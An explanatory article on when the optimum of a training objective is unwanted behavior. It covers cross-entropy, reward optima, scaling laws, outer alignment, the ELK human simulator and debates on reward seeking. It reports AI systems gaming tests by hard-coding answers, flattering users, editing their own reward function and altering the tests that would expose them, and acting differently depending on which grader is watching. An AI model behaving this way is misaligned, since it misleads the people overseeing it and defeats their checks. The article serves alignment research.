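# When the training objective's optimum is behavior developers do not want

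## What it means to minimize a loss completely

Developers build most modern AI models, including chatbots and image generators, with machine learning rather than by writing rules for the model's behavior. They choose a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from what the training data calls for, and an automatic procedure lowers it as far as it can. In reinforcement learning, a related method, the procedure raises a score called the reward as far as it can. The optimum of the training objective is the behavior that gives the lowest possible loss or the highest possible reward.

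In several known cases, the optimum of the training objective is behavior the developers do not want. A model that minimized its loss completely would recite its training data or copy common human mistakes, and a chatbot that maximized its reward completely might flatter its users. Researchers disagree about whether good behavior therefore depends on training that falls short of the optimum.

### How training lowers a loss

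A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called parameters. A training step runs the model on some examples and computes the loss and its gradient, which gives for each parameter the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. The step then moves every parameter a short distance in the opposite direction, which lowers the loss. *Landscapes and Gradient Descent*, a section of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the step as x ← x − η∇f(x), where x stands for the parameters, f for the loss, ∇f(x) for the gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Gradient descent repeats this step, and all the standard training algorithms for deep learning are refinements of it.

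Each training step uses only the loss, so anything developers want but did not put into the loss has no direct effect on the step. Training also lowers the loss gradually, and a run can end well before the loss reaches its minimum. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) uses separate symbols for the parameters at the end of training and the parameters with the lowest loss, because the two can differ.

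### What cross-entropy rewards

A language model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for a single prediction equals −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that followed. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 nats if the model gave that token a probability of 50%, 2.30 nats at 10%, and 4.61 nats at 1%. The loss grows without limit as p approaches zero, so it is very large when a model all but rules out something its data contains.

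Averaged over a source of text, cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the source. Even then the loss does not reach zero, because the source is partly unpredictable, and the loss that remains is the entropy of the source. *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) proves that, in general, the average next-token loss equals the entropy of the data plus the KL divergence from the data to the model, a measure of how far apart the two probability distributions are. The model cannot change the entropy, so training can lower the loss only by reducing the divergence.

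Suppose ten texts discuss the common but false belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Six say that it does and four deny it. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each verdict is a single word and that nothing earlier in the text hints at it. A predictor that gives probability p to the false verdict then has an average loss of −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p) on that word.

| Probability given to "it causes arthritis" | Average loss in nats |
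|---|---|
| 1% | 2.77 |
| 10% | 1.42 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.98 |

The loss-minimizing predictor affirms the false claim 60% of the time, and its loss of 0.67 nats is the entropy of the source. A predictor that denies the claim 90% of the time is much more accurate about knuckles but has a loss of 1.42 nats, of which 0.75 is divergence from the texts. Gradient descent moves the second predictor toward the first. If the model has one parameter, the log-odds of the false claim, the gradient is p − 0.6, where p is the probability the model gives that claim. At p = 10% the gradient is −0.5, and one step with a learning rate of 1 raises p to about 15%. Further steps keep raising p, and the gradient shrinks, reaching zero only at 60%.

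The answer a user sees also depends on how developers choose it from the predicted probabilities. The loss-minimizing predictor makes the false claim six times in ten if they sample answers in proportion to their probabilities, and every time if they always take the most probable answer.

### How reinforcement learning differs

Cross-entropy training needs texts to imitate, whereas in reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, a scorer grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. According to *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025), most reinforcement learning on language models looks like supervised learning (training on given example answers), except that the model being trained generates the answers. The scorer may be a program that checks a solution to a mathematics problem. Where no such check exists, developers commonly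 score answers with a reward model, which they train on human comparisons of answers.

Under cross-entropy, the best predictor spreads its probability as the data does. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that under a plain reward, the best policy instead puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or divides it among the answers that tie for first place. Suppose the reward for each verdict on knuckles is the share of raters who favor it, 0.6 for the false claim and 0.4 for the denial. If the model makes the false claim with probability p, its expected reward is 0.4 + 0.2p, which is highest at p = 100%. The same split that led the model to make the false claim 60% of the time under cross-entropy leads it to do so every time under reward. Korbak and colleagues add that a flawless scorer would not remove the problem,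 since nobody wants a language model that can produce only one text, even the best one.

Developers usually soften this with a penalty on the KL divergence between the model and its starting point, multiplied by a strength β. With the penalty, the optimal policy gives each answer its starting probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 100%. If the knuckle predictor starts at 60%, a weak penalty of β = 0.1 puts the optimum at about 92%, and a strong one of β = 1 puts it at about 65%. A strong penalty limits what the model can gain from the scorer's mistakes, but it also keeps the mistakes the model started with.

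### The empirical, population and reward optimum

Unwanted optima come about in different ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

**The empirical optimum** is the behavior with the lowest loss on the finite set of examples used in training. If each of the ten knuckle texts opened with its author's name, a model with enough parameters could memorize which verdict follows each name, and its loss on those ten texts could fall arbitrarily close to zero, far below 0.67 nats. That low training loss wouldn't determine what the model writes after an eleventh name. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, are a practical example. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, explain that the training loss of a diffusion model is lowest when the model produces near-exact copies of its training images.

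More training data can prevent memorization in practice. A model of fixed size can store only so much, a larger dataset takes longer to memorize, and with unlimited data the empirical optimum and the population optimum become the same. But a model with enough capacity and training could still memorize any finite dataset in full.

**The population optimum** is the behavior with the lowest average loss over the whole source of the examples, as if data were unlimited. It reproduces what the source contains, including its errors, so training on a million knuckle texts instead of ten would only make the 60% figure more precise. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that, for a class of neural networks that read text in sequence, minimizing next-token loss yields a model whose next k tokens no test of limited size can reliably distinguish from the training distribution.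 This strongly guarantees fluency, but it also implies that the model makes any error such a test can spot about as often as the source does.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests language models on questions that some people answer wrongly. It defines imitative falsehoods as false answers that are likely under the training distribution. When asked about frequent knuckle cracking, OpenAI's early large language model GPT-3 answered that arthritis may develop. When asked for 1241 × 123, it gave 14,812 instead of 152,643. Lin and colleagues attribute the arithmetic error to the model not having learned its training distribution well enough. A lower loss should therefore help with the arithmetic, but it may well make the false answer about knuckles more likely.

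The population optimum depends on the prompt. If texts that open like a medical review mostly deny the link, a perfect predictor will mostly deny it after such an opening. The 60% figure applies when the opening reveals nothing about the kind of text that follows.

**The reward optimum** is the behavior that scores highest under the reward, and it exploits any errors in the scorer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mentions models that repeat rare tokens because a quirk in the reward model scores them well. Lambert distinguishes this from memorization, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. A model that exploits its scorer has actually improved at raising the score, but the score is an imperfect measure of what developers want. Training on more prompts of the same kind would therefore give the model more practice at the exploit.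 Fixing the problem requires a better scorer or a limit on how strongly training optimizes the score.

A shortage of data causes the problem only for the empirical optimum. With the other two, the developers have specified something other than what they want. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call the task of closing that gap the outer alignment problem. Under a stricter standard, an objective is "outer aligned at optimum" only if every model that performs optimally on it behaves as its developers want.

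### What can keep a model from the optimum

Underfitting here means ending training with a loss above the lowest achievable one. Textbooks often use the word more narrowly. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* uses it only for a model that does poorly on both training data and new data, typically because it is too simple to capture the pattern. The broader sense also covers a capable model whose developers ended training early, and it doesn't imply that the higher loss is harmful. For example, the predictor that denies the knuckle claim 90% of the time is underfitted, but it is the better source of medical advice.

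A model overfits when it fits its training examples, or the errors in their labels, at the expense of performance on what developers care about. The same textbook section compares two students preparing for an exam with past papers. One memorizes every answer and gets 100% on recycled questions but may freeze at a new one, while the other learns the patterns and gets about 90% on either kind. Developers check for overfitting by measuring the model's error on a validation set of examples held back from training.

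Whether a perfect fit to the training data is harmful depends on the task. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* notes that networks that classify images or text can typically fit every training example and still do well on new ones. Marion and Wu argue that an image generator cannot do both, because a generator that has fully memorized its training set produces only copies.

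Early stopping ends training before the loss has reached its minimum. Developers usually check the validation error after each pass through the data and stop once it has failed to improve by some small amount for a set number of passes. The method works partly because networks tend to fit correctly labeled examples before mislabeled ones, so stopping in between can let a network learn the pattern without the mistakes. But the validation set normally comes from the same source as the training set. In the knuckle example, the held-out texts also split six to four, so the validation error keeps falling until the predictor affirms the false claim 60% of the time. The usual stopping rule therefore doesn't detect that a model is learning to repeat a common error, though it can detect that a model has begun to recite its training data.

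A model may also end up away from an unwanted optimum without anyone having arranged it. Implicit regularization is the tendency of the architecture and training procedure to favor some solutions without explicit instruction. It matters most where many solutions have the same loss. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut point out in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) that models with more parameters than training data typically have several minimizers, and that the training method and its settings then strongly influence which one training reaches. Suppose a model has two weights and a single training example that requires them to add up to 2. The pairs (2, 0), (1, 1) and (50, −48) all fit perfectly. Gradient descent from (0, 0) moves both weights equally and arrives at (1, 1), the pair with the smallest sum of squares. *How Does the ReLU Activation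 Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) cites the general result for linear regression, that gradient descent converges to the zero-loss solution with the smallest sum of squared weights.

Gradient descent can even pass over the lowest point. The textbook section on gradient descent runs the method on f(x) = x cos(0.15πx), which has a deep, sharply curved minimum near x = 7.27, with a value of about −7.0, and a shallow, flatter one near x = −1.83, with a value of about −1.2. Two runs start from x = 10 and differ only in their learning rate. The run with a learning rate of 0.5 settles in the deep minimum, but at a learning rate of 2, each step near that minimum overshoots by more than the last, and the run ends up in the shallow one. With a learning rate of η, gradient descent can settle only where the curvature is no more than 2/η, however low the loss may be elsewhere.

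A restraint of this kind depends on the run's settings, which developers change for reasons such as speed or a better score. They also build larger models, which can store more, and train them for longer. If the optimum is unwanted, the question is what keeps trained models away from it and whether that will last.

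## The view that an objective must be good at its optimum

One answer is that developers should choose an objective whose optimum is good, so that better training brings the model closer to what they want and nothing has to keep it away from the optimum.

Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave this view its usual form in 2020. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares ways of training advanced AI partly by whether people would like a model that really was trying to optimize its loss or reward. *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) gives a more exact definition. An objective is outer aligned if all models that perform optimally on it "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data" are intent aligned, meaning roughly that the goals they pursue would not lead them to do things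 people judge bad or dangerous. An objective fails this standard, which Hubinger calls "outer aligned at optimum," if even one of its optimal models is unsafe.

One reader asked which source the definition's infinite data should come from, and Hubinger added a footnote saying he meant a model with optimal loss on every data point it ever encounters. This drew the objection that a model only ever encounters a finite number of data points, so one that had memorized the answers to them could meet the standard without being intent aligned. If the standard required optimal performance only on the training examples, almost no objective would pass. Hubinger replied that he needed the optimal answer on every input the model is ever actually given, including those it receives after release. The standard therefore concerns the population optimum and the reward optimum. An image generator that reproduces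 its training pictures has reached the empirical optimum, but that alone does not show that its objective fails Hubinger's test.

### Why an optimum that nobody reaches could matter

Hubinger accepted that practical training never reaches perfect loss. The argument for judging an objective by its optimum anyway has three steps:

1. Developers make models more capable largely by lowering the loss.
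2. A lower loss means that the model is closer to the optimum.
3. If the optimum is bad, and a model behaves well only because it falls short, then the shortfall that protects its users shrinks as models improve.

Hubinger explained this using Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimize hard for it. A loss that produces good behavior in today's models may stop doing so when better methods reduce it further. If the optimum is good, the loss at least remains a valid guide at the extreme. He did not claim that a good optimum guarantees good behavior, since a model can still go wrong before reaching it, for example by learning a goal that matches the loss only on its training data.

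He also had a practical reason for judging the objective separately from the rest of training, since objectives last longer than architectures. Researchers replaced the simple early designs for image classifiers with better ones, but the task stayed the same. A safety argument that relied on the quirks of the old designs would have gone out of date with them.

The standard also gives developers a way to choose between objectives. Hubinger favored imitative amplification, in which a model learns to imitate a person who can consult the model. Its optimum is an enormous tree of people consulting one another, and developers can at least reason about what such a tree would do. If training instead rewards the model for a person's approval, the optimum is whatever behavior wins the most approval, and Hubinger saw no comparable way to work out what that behavior would be.

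### What the scaling law adds

The first two steps are claims about real training runs, and there is good evidence for both. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 language models of various sizes on various amounts of text. They used the results to design Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training used the same amount of compute as that of an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on all 19 parts of a standard collection. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

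Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula, now called a scaling law, to the final losses of their models:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters on the right stand for constants estimated from the data. Each term has its own meaning:

- E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which should equal the entropy of the text.
- A/N^a is the extra loss of a perfectly trained model that has only N parameters.
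- B/D^b is the extra loss that comes from ending training after a limited number of steps on a limited sample. Hoffmann and colleagues compare this term to early stopping.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated the constants as E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. With these values, the formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752, or about 1.974 nats per token. This is about 0.157 nats above the floor, E, and that gap is 8% of Chinchilla's loss. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 2.000 nats, only 0.026 higher than Chinchilla's, so a small reduction in loss can come with a large gain in ability.

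In principle, adding both parameters and training text can close the 0.157-nat gap, but adding only one cannot. With unlimited text, a model of Chinchilla's size would still be 0.081 nats above the floor. Increasing both parameters and text tenfold, which takes about a hundred times the computation, reduces the gap to 0.069 nats, and doing so again reduces it to 0.030.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) shows that adding parameters and data reduces only the model's divergence from the source and leaves E unchanged. In the knuckle example, scaling up therefore moves a model toward the predictor that affirms the false claim 60% of the time.

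But L is an average over all tokens, so it does not show which words account for the remaining gap. A predictor that denies the knuckle claim 90% of the time incurs an extra loss of 0.75 nats on one word. If one token in a thousand were like this, the average would rise by only 0.00075 nats. Even the gap of 0.030 nats would leave room for one such word in every 25 tokens. A falling loss therefore limits the total number of such departures, but a model could come very close to the floor and still correctly deny the knuckle claim.

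The law also describes models that see most of their text about once. It measures progress toward the population optimum and does not predict how much a model will recite if developers train it on the same text many times.

### How firmly researchers know the distance

The constants have been revised since 2022. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the results of 240 of the original models from the colors of points in a published chart, and their formula fits those results much better. With the original estimates, E is 1.693 and Chinchilla is 0.227 nats above the floor. The correction brings Chinchilla about a third closer to the floor. The original estimates were off because the published exponents were rounded and because Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program stopped before reaching its minimum. It stopped early because they averaged the errors over the models instead of adding them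 up.

The early stop also made the original estimates look far too precise. One exponent governs how best to divide computation between parameters and text. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that its published confidence interval would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) checked this against the chart and obtained an interval more than forty times as wide. The main finding, that developers should increase parameters and text in equal proportion, held up.

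More recent work questions the formula itself. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that it makes errors of several percent for models with very little or very much text for their size, because it treats the effects of N and D as independent. They raise the sum of the two shrinking terms to a fitted power k:

L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

This cut the average error for the largest held-out models from 5.17% to 0.70% on their own training runs, but only from 2.46% to 2.31% on another team's. The loss still falls whenever N or D rises, so the change does not reverse the argument's conclusion.

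Forecasts far beyond the existing runs are much less certain. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and looked for other constants that fit at least as well as those from the standard method. Within each set, estimates of the computation a larger model would need to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146, depending on the fit. Poor fitting methods explain some of this spread, but on artificial data, even two fits within 1% of the best possible differed by a factor of about 75.

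Researchers even disagree about whether a substantial floor exists. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted a rival formula to models of program code and obtained a floor close to zero. As support, it notes that a long enough opening usually has only one continuation in the data, so a model that can use a long context can predict the next part with little uncertainty. This is weak evidence about the population optimum, because an opening that occurs once in a dataset must have only one continuation there, even if the programmer could easily have written something else.

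The best recent estimate suggests that large models are already fairly close to the floor. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from the losses of publicly released models to estimate a floor of 0.593 bits per byte of text. Kimi-K2-Base, the best model in the comparison, has a loss of 0.638, of which 0.044, or 7%, is above the floor. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base is 0.089 above it. These figures apply when a model sees at most 512 bytes of text, roughly a paragraph. The floor is also the kind of extrapolation that Mlodozeniec and Frei warn about.

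### Optimal on which data?

"Infinite data" is undefined until the source of the data is specified. Suppose a tenth of the knuckle texts came from medical reviews that always deny the claim, and nothing in the opening showed which kind of text would follow. The best predictor would then affirm the claim 54% of the time, or 6% if nine tenths came from such reviews. Even infinite text from either mixture would not settle which one developers should use.

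In *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020), John Wentworth concludes from the same problem that outer alignment should cover the training data as well as the loss. His example is birth control. Evolution selected people for reproductive success in an environment without contraceptive pills, so a desire for them didn't reduce the number of children people had. In the modern environment it does. Wentworth counts this as an outer alignment failure because success in the old environment is a different objective from success in the new one. On his version, an objective fails if there could be a system that does well in training and badly after release. If the objective passes, only imperfect optimization can produce a bad model.

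A commenter objected that no training environment is identical to the world in which people will use the model, so nearly every problem would count as an outer alignment failure. Hubinger replied that his own definition covered only the objective, not the training process. Wentworth then restated his argument to fit both usages. In this version, a model is guaranteed to be aligned if its objective is outer aligned, it is fully optimized and there are no generalization errors. Others, including Alex Turner, reject the division of the problem into inner and outer alignment. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023) summarizes Turner's essay.

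Whether a pure predictor can pass the test also depends on the choice of source. Hubinger had judged two prediction-based proposals to be probably outer misaligned. He reasoned that an ideal predictor would weigh every program that could have produced its data. Some of those programs might simulate agents that predict correctly for a while to gain influence over whoever relies on the predictions.

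Lukas Finnveden's *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* disputes this. Imitating a person means predicting what they will do, so if prediction fails the test, Hubinger's favored imitative amplification must fail it too. Finnveden argues that neither has to fail. A model with optimal loss on every input it ever receives cannot pursue anything else, because any change to its answers would make at least one of them worse. A predictor that acts against its users after release is therefore not optimal. Training could still produce such a predictor, because it selects the model using limited data.

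Finnveden makes an exception for predictions that affect their own outcome. If people act on a model's forecasts, the forecasts with the lowest loss may be those that lead people to make the world easier to predict.

He also acknowledges that optimal performance is hard to define for a model like GPT-3, which learned from a fixed set of internet text and then received prompts that never appeared there. He suggests, among other options, imagining all the ways history could have gone since some past date, keeping the histories that contain the same training text, and testing the model on the other text people wrote in them. He calls this definition contrived, and it shows how much the phrase "infinite data" leaves undefined.

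Finnveden's argument is convincing within its narrow scope. It shows that a perfect predictor would not scheme against its users, but not that it would tell them the truth, because a perfect predictor must match every label, including the wrong ones.

### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents the problem of wrong labels as a thought experiment. A model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show after a given series of actions, and a planning program picks actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras so that a diamond appears safe in its vault after a thief has taken it.

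The predictor's internal calculations may represent the theft even though the predicted video looks normal. Developers would therefore like to train a reporter, an extra component that answers questions about what really happened. People supply the answers for training, using situations simple enough for them to judge. At least two kinds of reporter could do well:

- A direct translator uses the predictor's internal representation of events to give the true answer.
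- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

*Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the human simulator as taking only the observations from the predictor and filling in everything else as a human would. The center's *ELK prize results* explains that the human simulator therefore gives the same answer whether the diamond is safe or stolen, if the video is the same in both cases.

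When all the labels are correct, the two reporters have the same loss. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that training then does not favor the truthful one, and something other than the loss will determine which one it produces. Even a tie is a problem under Hubinger's standard, because one of the optimal reporters would describe a stolen diamond as safe.

Predictable human errors in the labels break the tie between the direct translator and the human simulator, because the simulator can achieve a lower loss. Suppose that people label 1,000 yes-or-no questions and make 20 errors that a good model of human judgment could predict. A direct translator gives a different answer from the label on those 20 questions. Its lowest possible average loss is 0.098 nats, which it gets by assigning 98% probability to the true answer on every question. A human simulator can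 predict all 1,000 labels, so its loss can approach zero.

The advantage depends on the errors being predictable. If the 20 wrong labels were random slips, neither reporter could predict them, and both would have a loss of about 0.098 nats. Careless mistakes are therefore less of a threat than mistakes that everyone makes.

Finnveden suggests that, for data with human labels, the optimal answer is the one the labeler would have given. By that definition the human simulator is optimal, even when tampered cameras would fool every labeler. Developers who want the truth need labels that are better than unaided human judgment, and more labels of the same quality will not help.

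This argument is about which reporter has the lower loss, and training may not produce that one. A human simulator needs a detailed model of human judgment, which may be harder to learn than direct translation. Researchers can measure whether stronger models copy predictable human errors, as OpenAI did by giving Codex, its code-writing model, prompts that contained bugs.

### A different failure for each kind of training

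The scaling law covers only text prediction, but developers now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning. In 2026 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, extended the argument to all of training. He claims that each stage has a characteristic failure that follows from what it rewards.

| Training stage | What the stage favors | Failure | Byrnes's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of text and of example answers | Predicting the next token | Any of the vices in human writing | Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 urged a journalist to leave his wife |
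| Learning from human comparisons | Human approval | Sycophancy | OpenAI's GPT-4o |
| Reinforcement learning with automatic checks | Passing the check | Ruthlessly literal pursuit of the check | The hacking of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in an incident involving OpenAI |
| Reinforcement learning with an AI judge | The judge's approval | Lying and trickery where the judge can be fooled | Recent models that try to appear successful on hard tasks |

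As a rule of thumb, Byrnes expects each failure to occur more when developers make more use of the training stage it belongs to. The failures can also occur together in one model. He suggests that a model trained with both automatic checks and an AI judge may learn to recognize which one is grading it and adjust its behavior to match.

Byrnes thinks imitation is probably the least frightening stage, since developers can in principle remove bad examples from the text. But he adds that AI companies found models trained mostly by imitation less capable than they wanted, and have increasingly relied on the other stages since about mid-2024. If he is right, companies trying to improve their models are moving toward objectives whose optima are harder to fix than bad training text.

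The classification is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Byrnes offers one or two well-known cases for each stage and says he relies more on other people's reports than on heavy use of the models. One reader objected that bad examples in the training text cannot explain why the Bing chatbot behaved so much worse than other models of its time, which had presumably learned from similar text. Byrnes also acknowledges that developers can reduce each failure by other means, so a model could get more of one kind of training and still show less of the failure associated with it. To test the rule, researchers would need to vary the amount of one kind of training while keeping the others fixed.

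## The view that the optimum says little about trained models

Judging an objective by its optimum makes sense only if training moves models toward that optimum. Some researchers doubt that it does. They think a model's behavior depends mostly on where the model starts, what it happens to try during training, and which changes gradient descent makes most easily. If so, two models could have the same high score and behave very differently outside training.

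### Reward as reinforcement

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, gave the best-known version of this argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Many people treat the reward in reinforcement learning as the goal of the trained model. Turner argues that reward only strengthens the computations that led to it. He later restricted the argument to policy-gradient methods, a family of algorithms that developers have often used on language models. The simplest of them changes the parameters θ after each action a as follows:

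θ ← θ + ηR∇log π(a)

R is the reward, η is the learning rate and π(a) is the probability the model assigned to the action it took. The reward only scales the step, and the formula doesn't require the model to represent reward, let alone want it.

Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever the robot was computing at the time, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. The robot may later work out that the button changes it. But training has never strengthened a plan to get the button pressed, so Turner sees no reason for the robot to seize the button.

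Turner rejects the objection that training should produce systems that seek reward because it selects for high reward. By the same reasoning, evolution should have produced people who care only about reproductive success, and it did not. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that goes with it. If an agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favors agents that seek red objects just as much as agents that seek reward.

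A model also learns only from what it tries. Suppose it can either do its task, for a reward of 1, or alter the code that computes its reward, for a reward of 10. The optimum is to alter the code every time. But if the model tries this only once in a million attempts on average, there is about a 90% chance that it never does so in a run of 100,000 attempts. In that case, the larger reward has no effect on training. Mathematical guarantees that reinforcement learning finds the best policy typically assume that the learner keeps trying everything, which no real system does.

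Turner therefore advises researchers to stop looking for objectives that are safe to maximize and instead ask how training builds good habits of thought in a model. This is close to the opposite of Hubinger's advice. Yet Chris van Merwijk, who wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization* with Hubinger, commented that their paper already relied on the same account of how training works. Turner and Hubinger disagree mainly about what follows from that account.

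### Many models fit the same data

The second argument comes from learning theory and starts from the many zero-loss solutions that a large network usually has.

*Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017) trained image classifiers on 50,000 pictures with random labels. The networks fit every label, so they had enough capacity to memorize the whole set. But when a network of the same design fit all the correct labels, it also classified about 86% of new pictures correctly, so it had learned the pattern even though it could have memorized the labels.

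A model can even fit wrong labels perfectly and still do well on new data, which researchers call benign overfitting. Suppose 100 photographs are labeled +1 for a cat or −1 for a dog, and ten of the labels are wrong. The model receives an input x, which is +1 if the animal looks like a cat and −1 if it looks like a dog. It also has a separate input for each photograph, which is 1 for that photograph and 0 for all others. The model's output is wx plus the weight on the photograph's own input. For any value of w, those individual weights can make up the difference between wx and the label, so the loss can be zero. On a new photograph, the separate inputs are all 0, so the output is wx.

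| Value of w | Loss on the 100 photographs | Sum of squared weights | New photographs classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 0 | 37 | All |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | None, because the output is always 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 361 | None |

As in the earlier two-weight example, gradient descent from zero reaches the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which here is the first one. That solution has memorized all ten wrong labels, but they do not harm its answers on new photographs. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2020), Bartlett, Long and colleagues proved that this kind of result requires the data to have many more unimportant directions than there are training examples. The example meets this condition because every new photograph would have its own input.

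But overfitting is benign only if the errors are also scattered. Suppose instead that the ten wrong labels belong to the only ten dogs of one breed, and that the model has an input for that breed. The solution with the smallest sum of squares then outputs +0.82 for a new dog of that breed and classifies it as a cat. Overfitting can therefore be harmless when the labeling mistakes are careless, but not when they are predictable, like the mistakes that favored the human simulator. The argument also does not extend to image generators, which can fit their training set completely only by copying it.

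Training on the same data can also reach a worse solution if it starts from a bad point. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2020), Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas trained image classifiers on random labels first and then on correct ones. These classifiers fit the correct labels but did worse on new images than classifiers trained only on correct labels. Adding explicit regularization, such as a penalty on large weights, removed the harm. Without it, minimizing the loss did not guarantee a good solution, because the result depended on the starting point.

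This is strong evidence that the empirical optimum does not determine how a model behaves on inputs outside the training data. It does not refute Hubinger's standard, which also covers the inputs a model receives after release, where a classifier that labels new cats as dogs is far from optimal. Together, the two arguments imply that a good objective is not enough, as Hubinger accepted, and that a low training loss is weak evidence about which solution training has produced.

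### Gaming a task and seeking reward

Language models have since become known for cheating on their tasks, for example by writing a program that contains the expected test answers and does no calculation. People asked Turner whether this had proved him wrong. In a later essay he replied that the usual term, reward hacking, covers two kinds of behavior:

- Specification gaming means finding an unintended way to produce work that scores well. The hard-coded test answers are an example.
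- Reward optimization means trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the function that computes it.

Turner calls a system a reward optimizer if it would reliably rather get reward without completing the task than complete the task without getting reward. He had argued only that reinforcement learning would not generally produce such systems, and he thinks nearly all the cheating seen so far is specification gaming.

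His main evidence comes from *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024). Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming, from political flattery to falsified checklists. They then put it in a setting where it could edit its own reward function. Turner says it did so 8 times in about 33,000 trials, but the paper reports 45 times in 32,768. In 7 of those 45 cases, the model also altered the tests that would have exposed it.

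Even the higher figure is only about one trial in 700, which supports Turner's claim that such models rarely seek the signal itself. But a model not trained on the series never edited its reward in 100,000 trials. Training on milder gaming apparently made tampering more likely, although no task in the series had rewarded tampering.

Turner has since made two falsifiable predictions. The first is that nobody will publish a credible demonstration of a reward optimizer that arose from standard reinforcement learning. To count, the system would have to choose reward over task completion more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and also interfere with the reward signal itself. It must not have been told to maximize reward or trained on examples of doing so. The second prediction is that, even if such a system appears, nobody will show that reinforcement learning alone was responsible. The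 rival explanation is that the model was imitating stories about misbehaving AI. Researchers could rule this out by, for example, reproducing the result in a model that had never read about AI.

He also withdrew one of his original arguments. In 2022 he reasoned that a system early in reinforcement learning would not yet know about reward, so training would strengthen other motives first. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and he now accepts that reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He adds that models may learn from such text that clever AIs pursue reward and then act accordingly, and that developers could probably make a model prioritize reward just by telling it to. He therefore considers reward optimization more likely than he did, though he still does not expect it to arise spontaneously.

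### Can training produce a model that pursues reward?

In reply to Turner's original essay, Paul Christiano argued that a model with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to score higher by picking the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Gradient descent should therefore favor the first approach over time. Steven Byrnes answered that early training may leave a model wanting to complete tasks, and that a capable model could then avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Christiano thought this would require reward and task completion to coincide perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition.

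Lukas Finnveden distinguished two cases by how often reward and the intended task differ. If they differ only when a model seizes control of the reward, the model may never encounter the difference during training. If they differ slightly all the time, as they do when people grade the answers, a model can nearly always earn slightly more reward by working out what the grader wants. Byrnes agreed that the second case gives reward-seeking an advantage but noted that regularization could still favor a different policy.

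A simple training algorithm can also produce a model that does its own learning. Suppose a model repeatedly chooses between two levers, only one of which gives a reward, and the rewarded lever changes from time to time. A network without memory learns to pull whichever lever was rewarded during training and keeps pulling it after a change. If the network receives its past rewards as input, the same algorithm can teach it to switch levers after a few failures without further changes to its parameters. The algorithm only reinforced actions, but it produced a policy that tracks reward. Turner's claim therefore has exceptions even when it is limited to simple algorithms.

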